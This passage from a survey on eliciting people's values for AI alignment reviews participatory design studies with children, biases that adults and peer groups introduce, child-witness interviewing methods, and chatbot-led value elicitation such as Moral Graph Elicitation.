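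Most of these statements are closer to preferences than to values. A child may want the facts because she cares about truth, or because she has homework on ancient Egypt. Caelenberghe and colleagues had chosen the 17 statements from a museum association's guidance, so sorting the cards alone could not reveal a value that nobody had anticipated. They therefore also recorded what the children said as they sorted, and labelled new values separately from those on the cards.

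In a workshop on AI companions, described in *Kids Leading the AI Conversation*, Bello, Pejoska and Güler (2025) asked seven children aged 7 to 10 to design their ideal AI assistant, after talking with their parents about how they understood and used AI. An AI tool turned the children's descriptions into posters. One ten-year-old thought a poster was not enough, so he had an AI write the code for a working assistant called Jeff, the Buddy, and hoped to make money from it.

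The children's comments could almost serve as rules for a chatbot. One said, "AI should only do exactly what I ask it to do." Another liked it when AI asked questions that made them think. A chatbot could not fully satisfy both, because asking such a question without being told to would go beyond the first child's request. One child said of AI, "It is not my friend", while another said, "I trust it because it is my friend." The seven children were recruited mostly through friends and word of mouth, and many of their parents worked in fields related to AI, so other children might well hold different views.

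These techniques suit different ages. In *Existing Literature on Child-Centered Design and the Ways Children Have Been Involved*, Veldhuis, Kenny and colleagues (2024) reviewed 49 studies of children's involvement in AI. They list sketching, simple models and acting out an interaction for children under 8, and storyboards for those aged 8 to 10 and older. They also recommend starting with activities that bring children to a similar understanding of AI. This helps everyone take part, but it gives adults another chance to influence what the children say.

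About 18% of the studies included children with disabilities, but only 8% demonstrated methods that supported different bodies and abilities. Those studies involved children with low vision or autism. The review mentions none designed for children with intellectual disabilities or children who do not speak. Some of the methods might adapt well. For example, a child who does not speak could move cut-outs like those in the food-web project, or choose what a machine does next in a story, as long as the choices included the one she wanted.

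### Children who write rules and test them

Dwivedi's storyboards described machines that nobody built, so the children could not find out whether they would like them. Newer sessions let children try what they design. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) worked with 76 children aged 7 to 9 at five American elementary schools. Each child brought a favourite toy and used a tool called ToyTalk to make a chatbot version of it. The children answered questions such as "What is your toy's job or special purpose?", and the tool added their answers to the instructions given to a language model before each conversation. They could then talk to the toy, change its instructions and try again.

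Most of the children's rules were about how to treat other people. Of the 71 children whose designs the researchers could analyse, 41 wanted the toy to be civil, for example by not bullying or using bad words, and 27 wanted it not to hurt anybody. These expectations varied little between stuffed animals, cars and dolls. Some of this similarity may come from the worksheets, which asked what the toy could and could not do and offered lists of words to choose from.

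The children revealed other expectations when the toys made mistakes. The researchers found 58 episodes in which a toy departed from what a child had asked for or established. In 36 of them, the toy forgot something or contradicted its own identity. One child had to tell a toy, "Your name is Will", and later asked for its name to check. Few adults would think to ask a seven-year-old whether a chatbot should have a consistent identity, but many children evidently cared about it once it went wrong. The count depends partly on the model's weaknesses, since the children had no reason to complain about things it did well.

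In response, the children edited their rules in only three of the 58 episodes, and usually corrected the toy in conversation instead. A researcher who collected only the written rules would have missed most of these corrections.

One child went through almost the whole process of writing and testing a rule. The class had read *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, and the child told the toy that the caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday, then asked where he found them. The toy replied that he ate them on Tuesday. The toy then got a new rule not to make up story details and to correct mistakes in questions. When the child repeated the question, the toy corrected the day again and added that the story doesn't say where the pears came from.

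Only the last part of that answer could be due to the new rule, since the toy had corrected the day without it. Even that is uncertain, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Measuring the rule's effect would take many attempts with and without it. The class was also learning about AI mistakes that week, so the rule may reflect the lesson more than a concern the child already had.

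The related project *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* tested on a larger scale whether chatbots behaved as their makers intended, using an AI model to grade replies from 61 chatbots built by pupils aged 10 to 18. On a scale from 1 to 4, the chatbots averaged 3.1 for following the pupils' rules but 2.5 for serving the purpose the pupils gave them. A rule such as "only answer physics questions" is easier to follow and to check than a general purpose such as helping people to enjoy physics.

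The pupils also revised rules more than any other part of their designs, with 31% of all changes made there. But the tool had no field for privacy, so a pupil who cared about it had to mention it in another field. A design may also be a joke or an experiment. Of 34 chatbots that the younger pupils built for fun, ten were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. The pupils who made them may not want their homework helper to do the same.

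### From Alan's storyboard to a test

Alan's emotion machine shows that it takes a lot of work to turn a drawing into a rule that a chatbot could follow. The simplest translation would be "If the user seems sad or angry, try to make them feel better." This keeps Alan's aim but drops the emotion detector, which was only his means of achieving it. A chatbot that receives only text would have to judge emotions from what people write.

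The rule is still too broad. A researcher could return to Alan with three short stories in which the rule would have the chatbot cheer up a child. In the first, a girl is crying because her grandfather has died. In the second, a boy is angry because a teacher blamed him for something he did not do. In the third, a child has been told off and wants to be left alone.

Suppose Alan said that the boy was right to be angry, and that the machine should find out what had happened before trying to help. This would suggest he values being understood or treated fairly, and not just not feeling bad. The researcher could then propose a narrower rule: "If the user seems upset, find out what happened before trying to cheer them up. If they want to be left alone, stop." If Alan said instead that the machine should cheer everyone up right away, the first version would be closer to his view, even if the researcher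 disliked it.

The narrower rule leads directly to test cases. Each needs a message for the chatbot and a description of what counts as following the rule:

| What the user writes | A reply that follows the rule | A reply that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Her grandfather has died and she can't stop crying | Offers sympathy and asks whether she would like to talk about him | Tells a joke to distract her |
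| His teacher blamed him for something he did not do | Asks him to explain what happened | Tells him to calm down |
| She has been told off and wants to be left alone | Says that she can come back later, and ends there | Keeps asking what is wrong |

A developer could run each case many times, as with the caterpillar question, and count how often the model follows the rule. Alan should also see some of the replies, because he may find it hard to judge whether an adult's sentence captures what he meant, but he can easily tell whether a reply is what he wants from his machine.

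The rule also has to fit with other rules. If the child who wants to be left alone adds that somebody is hurting her, the chatbot should not simply stop. Alan's design also rewards people for being happy, which in a chatbot might become flattery or encourage people to hide their sadness. A developer might reasonably leave that part out, but should record the decision and tell Alan why. Otherwise the company could claim to have followed a child's design when it had kept only the parts that suited it.

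### Comparing a session with preference data

Alan's rule would still be one child's view. Preference data can cover many more people, and researchers can compare their answers because the participants all do the same task, as in PRISM.

Design sessions rarely show how much children care about one value compared with another, even when dozens of children take part. In the toy study, 41 of 71 children wanted their toys to be civil. The other 30 may have wanted this too and not thought to mention it, or may have cared more about something else. In a preference dataset, everyone who compares a polite answer with a rude one has to consider the difference in politeness, whereas two storyboards may have nothing in common. Nobody can say whether Penny cares more about safety than Alan does about inner harmony, since neither had to choose between the two.

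But people can only choose between the answers in a dataset. If both replies to the angry boy tried to cheer him up, nobody could express the view that the chatbot should first ask what happened. Alan's storyboard, and the conversation about it, could supply both that option and the reason for it.

A developer could therefore use design sessions to decide what to ask, and then put the same question to many more children. Suppose 200 children compared two replies to the boy, one asking what happened and one telling a joke, and 150 preferred the reply that asked what happened. Under the formula that reward models use, that reply would score about 1.1 higher than the joke. The other 50 children might think that jokes help, or that a chatbot shouldn't ask about school. Those two reasons would call for different changes to Alan's rule, so the researcher would need to talk to some of the 50 before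 deciding what to do.

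## How adults and groups distort what children contribute

Adults shape the results of a design session by recruiting the children, choosing the topic, running the activities, and afterwards deciding what the designs mean and whether to use them. The children also influence one another. Developers who collect preference data make many of the same decisions, though they usually have annotators work separately.

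### Recruiting the children

Some design teams meet at a university and work with the same few children for months. One of them, at the University of Washington, took part in *Toys that listen, talk, and play* (2026), a study of AI toys. The adults had recruited its eight children, aged 6 to 11, through mailing lists, posters and word of mouth. These methods tend to reach families who already know the university or one another, and a parent has to agree. Three of the eight used AI every day. Their experience probably helped them discuss the toys, but a child who had never used AI might have worried about different things.

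Most studies do not rely on such teams. In *Child–Computer Interaction*, Lehnert, Niess and colleagues reviewed 272 papers published up to 2020 on designing and evaluating technology with children. About 38% of the studies took place in schools or other educational institutions, and 11% in laboratories. The children were mostly between 7 and 13. Three-quarters of the papers mentioned no group of children with a disability or developmental difference. Autistic children were the most common such group, involved in 7% of the papers. Disabled children may also have taken part in studies that didn't mention them, but readers can't tell whether the methods worked for those children.

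Poorer countries are probably under-represented as well. In *How WEIRD is CHI?*, Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021) examined papers from CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, and found that 73% of the findings came from Western participants, who represent less than 12% of the world's population. That figure is not specific to children. GroupLens, a research lab, summarised a review of papers published between 2011 and 2019 at the main conference on designing for children. The reviewers saw growing interest in technology suited to different cultures but little work that acted on it, and suggested including more children from ethnic minorities and poor families.

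Sharma, Howell and colleagues (2024), in *Promoting Criticality through Design Futuring with Young Children*, ran workshops in India, Finland and the United States, partly because the three lead researchers came from those countries. In one workshop, with a class from a government school in a low-income part of an Indian city, the moderator used both Hindi and English, as the children did at school. Choosing countries this way was sensible, because a researcher who grew up nearby is more likely to understand what a child means, but it leaves out places that few such researchers come from. The team collected no data on the children's social backgrounds, and the workshops had different topics, so it is hard to say why the children's ideas differed between countries.

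The counterpart in preference data is the annotator pool, which in PRISM was English-speaking adults with an account on a recruitment website. Survey researchers often correct an unbalanced sample by giving some answers more weight. If disabled children make up 10% of all children but only two in a sample of 100, an analyst can count each of the two about five times. Those two then represent all disabled children, and weighting can't help a group with no members in the sample. Weighting is hardly worth trying in a team of eight children.

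Design researchers have a more practical remedy, which is to work with whole school classes. These include children whose parents would never have answered a poster, but each child gets less attention. *Collaborative Design Thinking (CoDeT)* (Van Mechelen, Laenen and colleagues, 2019) describes settings in which one adult looks after 15 to 20 children, who then have to work largely by themselves.

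### Adult authority and leading stories

In a project on preventing bullying at two Flemish schools, researchers asked 49 children aged 9 and 10 what to do if an invention based on their ideas made money. A boy wanted to buy a PlayStation for the class. A girl wanted to help children in other schools. The researchers then proposed spending the money on further research, which suited them, and the children all shouted "Yes!" Van Mechelen, Zaman and colleagues report this as a consensus in *Applying the CHECk tool to Participatory Design Sessions with Children*, although they acknowledge that researchers may influence children's answers in such discussions. A private vote on all three proposals would have given the researchers a better idea of whether the boy still preferred his own.

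The researchers introduced the topic by telling the children about Miss Anneleen, an invented teacher whose pupils left one another out at playtime and who had asked her brother, a researcher, for help. Some children doubted the story at first, but its many details convinced them. Van Mechelen and colleagues recognise the paradox of using what they call a "half lie" in a method meant to make research more honest.

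The children later drew a class they would definitely not want to join. They did this at home, and the researchers worked the drawings into the next part of the story. The drawings brought in the children's own experience, but the children had already heard about Miss Anneleen's class. If a child drew someone standing alone in the playground, she may have seen this at school or remembered it from the story. The researchers could have told these apart by asking for the drawings first, or by telling some classes a different story.

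According to the CoDeT study, the story also helped children keep to the task, and many of them sympathised with the characters and retold it without prompting. A vague request to "design something for your class", with no story, might have produced fewer ideas about bullying, or none.

Researchers who practise cooperative inquiry, Druin's method, try to reduce adult authority by changing how adults and children work together. *AI just keeps guessing* (2025) lists four conditions that Yip and colleagues proposed for an equal partnership: adults and children build trust, adults make sure children's ideas are valued, everyone makes things together, and children develop their ideas through discussion. The list can help a facilitator notice that she has been doing all the talking. But trust might also make a child keener to please her, so researchers would still need to check whether children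 in such a team disagree with adults more readily.

When researchers collect preference data, written instructions take the place of both the facilitator and the story. If the instructions define a good answer as warm and friendly, an annotator who thinks chatbots should be less friendly has to ignore either the instructions or her own view. She has little opportunity to object. McKee (2023) points out in *Human Participants in AI Research* that most researchers expect participants only to respond as directed, while the researchers control the tools, the payment and how the results are used.

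Developers can measure this influence more easily than design researchers. They can randomly assign annotators different instructions for the same pairs of answers and see how many choices change. A design researcher could do the same with stories, but would need many classes, because children in one class hear and discuss the same version.

### Pressure within the group

The Flemish researchers had noticed in an earlier project that children can also hold one another back. *Designing Technologies for and with Children* (Van Mechelen, 2016) describes this project, which involved 103 children aged 9 and 10 at three schools. Teachers helped form teams of four to six that mixed boys and girls with different abilities. At each school, the children attended four sessions of about two and a half hours on arts and culture education, in which they designed, for example, a learning website and technology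 for museum visits. One researcher led each session while another watched and took notes. The researchers filmed the sessions and wrote a report straight afterwards, then looked for patterns in the notes, videos, presentations and designs.

Six problems recurred in the children's teams. In some teams, a popular or forceful child pushed ideas through while shyer children gave up. Some children let the others do the work. One boy did this in almost every session, whichever team he was in, and then tried to take the credit during the presentation. Joking could also take over. In one session, two of five children began by giggling over silly ideas, and halfway through, the whole team cared more about having fun than about the task.

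In other teams, children couldn't agree because they refused to give up their first ideas, or they worked separately so that they didn't have to agree. One team's museum guide was a device for shrinking artworks into souvenirs, a pair of holographic glasses and an electronic notebook, all joined by drawn ropes. The sixth problem was too much agreement. A team that seemed to get on well kept adding functions to a high-tech fur coat, apparently to please every member, and finally presented it as "the everything fur coat".

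These problems affect what a researcher can learn about values. The fur coat doesn't show what any of its designers would give up to keep something else. A design by a team with one dominant child may represent only that child's values. Joking is harder to interpret. Van Mechelen suggests that the children may not have felt that the problem was theirs, and adults had chosen the topic. If so, the joking expressed the children's view of the topic, and a facilitator who only restored order would have missed it. The study gives examples of each problem but doesn't count the teams affected, although mild forms of letting others do the work were very common.

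In the later project on bullying, the researchers tried several remedies:

| What they tried | What they hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Each child had a role, such as timekeeper | Everyone would contribute | The roles caused arguments at first, and worked better with badges listing the duties and a task for each role |
| Each team had limited materials, such as one pair of scissors | Children would plan together | Some teams quarrelled, but talked more constructively once they had to settle disputes themselves |
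| Children voted for ideas with two stickers each | Teams would choose the best ideas | Many voted for their own ideas or for those their teammates promoted |
| Each team chose its own problem from the story | Children would care about the task | There was less disruptive joking than in the earlier project |
| Classmates judged the finished designs | Everyone would feel responsible | Children wanted to impress the class, but found it hard to say why they liked a design |
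| Teams discussed how they had worked together | The next session would go better | Some children blamed one another until the facilitator banned personal attacks |

Van Mechelen and colleagues judged the overall results positive, but they were assessing their own method and had no comparison group that did the same project without it. The earlier project is a weak comparison because its topic was different, and children may take bullying more seriously than museum visits. These remedies therefore have some practical support but no controlled test. Some could also create new distortions, since a child who wants to impress her classmates may present an idea that she expects them to like. Secret ballots would be better than stickers that teammates can see.

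Group pressure also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When people in the same team give similar answers, a standard formula estimates how many independent answers theirs are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of children, m is the size of each team, and r measures how alike the answers within a team are. It is 0 when teammates' answers are no more alike than answers from different teams, and 1 when they are identical. Suppose 100 children work in teams of five. If r is 0, their answers are worth 100 independent ones. If r is 0.5, they are worth about 33. If every team follows its leader, r is 1 and they are worth 20, so a report that "100 children wanted this" could rest on the views of 20.

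Researchers can reduce this problem by recording each child's view before the teamwork starts. The drawings that the Flemish children made at home could serve as this record. Researchers could compare them with the team's final design to see whose concerns were dropped, which a facilitator watching 20 children could easily miss.

Annotators usually work alone, so preference data largely avoids these problems but also loses the benefits of a group. When the team with the three-part museum guide presented it, other children asked whether anyone could carry something so heavy. The team gave contradictory answers and evidently hadn't thought about it. An annotator who overlooks a similar flaw in a chatbot's answer has nobody to point it out.

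### Naming the value

After a session, adults decide which ideas to develop and what the children cared about. Their categories limit what they can find, as the use of Rokeach's list for children's teachable machines showed, and their interests can do the same. Sharma and colleagues asked children to consider the ethical consequences of the technologies they imagined, then looked for signs of ethics and empowerment in the results and found both. The children may well have cared about these things, but the workshops were set up to bring them out, so the results don't show how much the children would have thought about them otherwise. The researchers are open about their approach, which allows readers to take it into account.

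Read and colleagues created CHECk, a tool to make researchers examine their motives before they involve children. The first of its two lists of questions asks what the researchers want to design, with which technology and which children, and why in each case. For their project on bullying, Van Mechelen and colleagues answered every "why" twice, labelling one answer "excuse" and the other "honest". Their excuse for choosing 9- and 10-year-olds was that, according to the literature, this was a good age for preventing bullying. The honest answer was that one of them needed another case for a PhD. They had chosen bullying partly because it was a hot topic that offered academic opportunities.

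The second list has questions about the project's purpose, funding, possible long-term results and possible publications, and about what the researchers will tell the children on each point. The answers sometimes differed. A Flemish government agency funded the project, but the children were to hear that the university paid the researchers. The planned explanation included the possibility that the researchers would sell the invention to schools and write about the children's ideas, but it left out the PhD.

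Before using CHECk, the lead researcher reviewed it and, with the rest of the team, identified four problems. CHECk helps researchers decide what to tell children, but not how to tell them. It does not distinguish the values of a project from those of the individual researchers. It treats values as fixed, although they may change as people work together. It also gives children no opportunity to express their own values about taking part.

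In response, the researchers added the story of Miss Anneleen. It helped them explain the project and start a discussion in which the children could express their values, as they did when they argued about the money. It did much less to separate the project's values from the researchers' own. Suppose a project aims to prevent bullying, but one researcher cares particularly about privacy. She may see a robot that watches the playground as a threat, while a colleague sees it as protection. If the checklist records only the project's aim, nobody will know why they disagree. Each researcher could write down her own concerns beforehand, and two researchers with different concerns could interpret the same design separately.

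In his thesis, Van Mechelen also criticises researchers for relying too heavily on what children say about their designs and neglecting the designs themselves. His alternative, GLID, has four steps: researchers establish a basis for the analysis, list a design's features, interpret how they are presented and organised, and work out the values behind them. They compare what the children built, drew, wrote and said. For example, a child might call her robot a friend but build it with a lock that only she can open. A researcher who considered only her words would miss the lock.

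GLID was applied to eleven designs from the Flemish schools. Its written steps let other researchers see how an analyst got from a feature to a value, so they can object to a particular step. But two adults could follow every step, agree with each other and still be wrong about the child. The most direct check is to go back to the child with examples, as a researcher might do with Alan and his emotion machine.

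Researchers impose labels on preference data too. They sort people's written reasons into categories, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale did with only moderate agreement, or remove entries that seem unhelpful, as the CoVal team did with "I like this". CHECk's questions would also suit these projects. For example, a company asked why it chose its annotators might answer that they reflect its users, when the real reason might be that a website could supply a thousand of them quickly.

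### Deciding whether to act

Even an accurate interpretation of children's contributions changes nothing if the adults have already decided. In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein compared public participation to a ladder on which each higher rung gives citizens more power. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, quote her warning that without a redistribution of power, participation lets those in charge "claim that all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit.

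Roger Hart, a researcher on children's environments, adapted the ladder for children in a 1992 essay for UNICEF. He did not regard the lowest three of its eight rungs (manipulation, decoration and tokenism) as real participation. On the fourth rung, adults give children a task and explain its purpose. On the fifth, they consult children and take their views seriously. On the sixth, adults start a project but share the decisions with children. On the top two, children start the project themselves, running it alone on the seventh and sharing the decisions with adults on the eighth. Hart did not think every project had to reach the top.

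Hart's description of tokenism closely fits some youth councils. In one of his examples, adults selected articulate, charming children for a panel but gave them little preparation and no chance to consult the other children they seemed to represent. An AI company's council of teenagers could avoid this if its members had time to prepare and asked other teenagers for their views first.

A child who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer probably does not know what the company does with her vote, which would put her below the rung for children who are given a task and understand it. Adult annotators may not be much better informed. McKee used a language model to examine papers from two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Only 17.5% of those that had collected new data from people reported obtaining consent, though others may have obtained it without saying so. AI researchers also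 disagree about whether annotators count as research participants.

A more serious charge is that participation can make a decision look legitimate when the people consulted had no real influence on it. Birhane and colleagues give the example of British colonial rule in the 1920s, which appeared participatory because it used local chiefs to enforce its rules. In AI, critics such as Sloane, Moss and colleagues call a similar practice "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, and McKee cites their argument that annotation can count as the first kind. So when a company boasts that thousands of people helped shape its model, it may mean people it paid to label answers, who had no say in what the labels were for.

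A company can consult people sincerely and still reject some of their advice. OpenAI could reasonably ignore a teenager who wanted no alerts about suicide, for instance. The consultation looks more like a sham if the company had already settled the question, or can't say what answer would have changed its mind. It can avoid misleading people by telling them in advance if it wants their opinion only on, say, the wording of alerts and not on whether alerts should exist.

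For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado, Madaio and colleagues examined 80 research papers on participatory AI and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most projects consulted people about particular settings but did not let them make the important design decisions. Many of the researchers had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. Delgado and colleagues note that some scholars call it "pseudo-participation" when people only choose between options that others have set. Most comparisons of chatbot answers fit this description. PRISM participants had somewhat more freedom because they chose what to talk about, and Anthropic's participants could propose their own rules.

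Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and found that people most often helped to define the problem, evaluate the system or oversee its use, and less often helped to develop or train the model. The catalogue left out projects in which people only supplied data, such as through ordinary annotation. The people whose choices train a model are therefore often not the people invited to discuss its purpose.

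Design researchers have developed several frameworks for describing how much influence children have. Iivari and colleagues used theirs to argue that adults often make the final decisions despite good intentions. Researchers can use these frameworks to identify the problem, but doing so does not give children more power.

AI developers could test how much influence children have by training a reward model on everyone's answers, training it again with the children's choices reversed, and comparing the results. In the earlier example in which teenagers made up 5% of annotators, the adults' favourite answer would win both times, so the teenagers' choices would not affect the outcome on that question.

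## Interviews that help a person put a value into words

Adults usually name a child's values for her after a design session, but in an interview she can help name them. The interviewer asks what she meant, suggests words, reads back a summary and changes it until she agrees. This should suit people who have a view but lack the words for it. However, the interviewer's suggestions can easily give her a view she didn't have. People who question child witnesses face the same problem, and psychologists have spent decades studying how to ask children questions without suggesting the answers.

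### Questioning child witnesses

One of the most thoroughly tested methods is the NICHD protocol, which researchers at the US National Institute of Child Health and Human Development created for interviewing children in criminal investigations. The interviewer first explains who she is and why they are talking. She then sets ground rules: the child can say "I don't know" and should correct her if she gets something wrong. After getting to know the child a little, she asks about a recent, neutral event so the child can practise giving a full account.

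The interviewer turns to the event under investigation only after these steps. The child describes it freely and may take a break. The interviewer asks focused questions only about details that are still missing, and follows them with more open prompts. She also asks how other people learned about the event, then closes the interview and ends on a neutral topic. The review *Forensic Interview Techniques in Child Sexual Abuse Cases* counts ten phases in all. A revised version for reluctant children builds rapport before the ground rules and offers more emotional support throughout. Several studies found that more children disclosed abuse with the revised version, according to *Assessing the Individual Interviewer Rapport-Building and Supportive Techniques of the R-NICHD Protocol*.

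The protocol's developers classify prompts by how much they leave to the child. The invented examples below apply their types to the question of whether a chatbot should keep a ten-year-old's secret:

| Type of prompt | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Lets the child choose what to describe | "Tell me about a time when somebody told you a secret." |
| Cued invitation | Asks for more about something she has mentioned | "You said you told your teacher. Tell me more about that." |
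| Directive question | Asks for one kind of detail about something she has mentioned | "When did you tell her?" |
| Option-posing question | Offers answers to choose from | "Should a chatbot tell your teacher, yes or no?" |
| Suggestive prompt | Introduces or implies an answer | "You'd want it to keep your secret, wouldn't you?" |

Whether a question is suggestive depends on what the person has already said as well as on the wording. Brown, Lamb and colleagues (2013), in *The NICHD Investigative Interview Protocol*, point out that asking a child to tell everything that happened at the ice arena is suggestive if she has never mentioned an ice arena. Similarly, "Tell me more about why privacy matters to you" sounds open but is suggestive if the interviewer mentioned privacy first. Anyone checking an interview for suggestion therefore needs to read the whole conversation, not just the questions.

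Studies of real investigations in Canada, Britain, Israel and the United States found that interviewers trained in the protocol asked more open questions and most children gave substantially more relevant details. Even young children can answer such questions. *Young Children* describes a field study in which 4- to 6-year-olds gave about as many details per open invitation as 7- and 8-year-olds. But investigators seldom know exactly what happened, so these studies can rarely show whether the details were correct.

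Brown and colleagues staged an event for 128 children aged 5 to 7 and interviewed them four to six weeks later to test the accuracy of their accounts. Open invitations drew answers that were more detailed than those to directive questions and no less accurate. The children were highly accurate overall, and most of their errors concerned minor details, but directive and yes-or-no questions were more likely to produce errors. The researchers also asked about an event that had never happened. Children who gave an account of it were less accurate about the real one. When the false event came first, children who had practised by answering directive and yes-or-no questions were the least accurate. So the way an interviewer prepares a child can affect how well the child handles a misleading question later.

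Open questions are not best for everybody. In another study that Brown and colleagues cite, the protocol worked best with 3- and 4-year-olds when interviewers relied heavily on directive questions. Interviewers have also used the protocol to get detailed accounts from children with intellectual disabilities. An interviewer might therefore begin with an open invitation and become more specific only if the child has little to say.

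This evidence concerns memories of events, which researchers can check against a recording, but they have no such check for a child's values. Suppose the ten-year-old says that she once told her teacher a friend's secret because the friend's brother was hitting her. The research on witnesses gives good reason to ask open questions about this and to take her account seriously. It is much less help in judging whether the interviewer is right to conclude that she values safety more than loyalty. The interviewer can at least wait to draw that conclusion until the child has described what she did and why.

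### Chatbots that ask the questions

A chatbot could interview far more people than trained psychologists could, and it would not get tired or impatient with someone who needs a long time to answer. But studies of AI systems interviewing children or people with communication difficulties are still hard to find. In one of the few, *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged 6 to 8 a video containing behaviour that could look abusive in another context. ChatGPT then questioned 40 of the children, chosen at random, and people with no training in interviewing questioned the other 38.

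ChatGPT asked fewer questions than the human interviewers, but about the same proportion were of the recommended kinds. Both obtained similar amounts of correct information, so ChatGPT obtained more per question. It also elicited less false information overall, but not per question, so this advantage seems to come from asking fewer questions. The human interviewers followed up more on what the children said.

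The result is encouraging for a tool that suggests questions to an interviewer. It is weaker evidence for letting a chatbot interview a child alone, because a human researcher asked the children ChatGPT's questions. Children might respond differently to a machine, and in experiments they have sometimes gone along with a robot's wrong answers. Trained interviewers would also have been a harder comparison for ChatGPT.

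Research with adults has gone further in asking about preferences and values. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed "generative active task elicitation", in which a language model uses a person's earlier answers to decide what to ask next. They recruited 388 participants for tasks on three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants had a five-minute interview with GPT-4, which asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge, depending on the group. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and some in the article task labelled existing examples.

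Participants then judged new cases, and GPT-4 used each person's interview or paragraph to predict their answers. If it gave "yes" a probability of 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The interviews led to better predictions than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or in seven when speed also counted toward the score. Participants generally found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less so.

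A paragraph someone writes about what they want can fail because they don't foresee the cases that will matter. One participant wrote that email addresses should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An interviewer could have asked about that case. Someone with an intellectual disability might benefit even more from concrete cases, since they wouldn't have to think of the exceptions themselves.

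Yes-or-no questions beat the written paragraphs on all three subjects in this study, although it had too few participants to establish this for the stolen bread. This result need not conflict with the advice on child witnesses, because the participants were adults who could easily say no or add an explanation. The scoring also could not detect a habit of agreeing. If a child said yes to everything, a model could score 0.95 by giving "yes" a probability of 95% on every new case, without learning anything about what she values.

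Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. For each new case, they compared the share of interviewed participants who said yes with the share among those who had written a paragraph, and found no overall shift. This is useful evidence, but it compares only averages, which could stay the same if an interviewer made half the participants more tolerant of stealing bread and the other half less tolerant.

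### From an interview to a values card

The model in Li's study had to predict judgements but did not have to state the values behind them. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, used a chatbot interview to put people's values into writing. They tried this method, Moral Graph Elicitation, with a sample of 500 Americans that matched the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

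Each participant chose one of three difficult messages to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. Another asked which weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. In the third, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old son do his homework instead of spending all his time at the computer. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when replying. If someone answered with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot could ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask about a time when the participant had lived by the value, or about a person they admired.

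These questions are meant to reveal what someone pays attention to when making a choice. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of such things that matter for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second concern reflects a value, because intimate conversation is part of what the person cares about in the friendship. The chatbot wrote such concerns on a "values card" with a title and a short summary, which the participant could edit until satisfied. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including some who had started with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder".

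Participants then judged other people's values. GPT-4 wrote stories about invented people who had moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link from the first value to the wiser one. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. The whole process took a typical participant 15 minutes.

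To find the wisest values, the researchers used PageRank, a formula devised for ranking web pages. It gives a value more credit for beating a value that has itself beaten others. For a simple graph, in which each value has at most one wiser value above it, the calculation is:

score = base + 0.85 × (sum of the scores of the values it beats)

The formula's usual setting is 0.85, and every value gets the same base. Suppose people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. If the base is 1, B scores 1, A scores 1.85 and D scores about 2.57. A and D each won one comparison, but D ranks higher because it beat A, which had beaten B.

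This could help small groups. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. The value that came up most often in these conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose towards the top as the researchers counted more links, but slipped slightly when they counted only votes. This example rests on about 13 conversations and one topic, but it suggests that a value from a few teenagers could rank highly without many teenagers voting, if the adults who read about it thought it wise. It would stay near the bottom if those adults didn't understand why it mattered.

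About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. They also rated it higher than other Americans rated the method behind Collective Constitutional AI, in which people vote on short statements. But people can recognise themselves in a card without having held the value before the interview. A polished card may also be hard to reject. One example card on honesty lists "SENSATIONS of openness or constriction that show if I fully endorse what I'm saying". Few people would put it that way themselves, and a ten-year-old might accept it because it sounds clever.

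The stories raise a similar problem. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change seem like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants were judging persuasive writing as well as the values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the votes and that nobody yet knew how far a convincing story could sway people. Researchers could test this by writing each story in both directions. If 70% of readers agreed that a parent became wiser by moving from obedience to curiosity, and 65% of a separate group agreed about the reverse, the votes would reflect the storytelling much more than the values. This test is probably more important now because today's models write better than GPT-4 did.

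The participants were adults, so the cards about a ten-year-old's homework came from people in the parent's position or older. A child might have said that the chatbot should find out why the boy dislikes the homework.

### Starting from a chatbot's mistake

Another approach lets people bring their own difficult cases. In *Co-Constructing Alignment* (Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues, 2026), 12 researchers from several disciplines kept a diary of moments when a chatbot's answer did not fit what made sense, felt right or seemed important to them. They noted what they had asked, where the answer went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. Two weeks later, they met in small groups and discussed what had happened, then why it mattered, and then which values were at stake.

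Arzberger and colleagues deliberately gave participants no list of values. One participant, who had asked for advice on designing a study, objected when the chatbot suggested involving people in the middle of a mental health crisis. Others complained about invented sources, or about answers to global questions that drew mostly on American material. The values they named included research integrity, care for people, respect and sustainability. The workshop did influence participants in smaller ways. The researchers defined values using examples of how participants wanted to think, such as critically or creatively, and asked each group to agree on one problem to solve. These instructions, or other members of the group, may have shaped some of the values.

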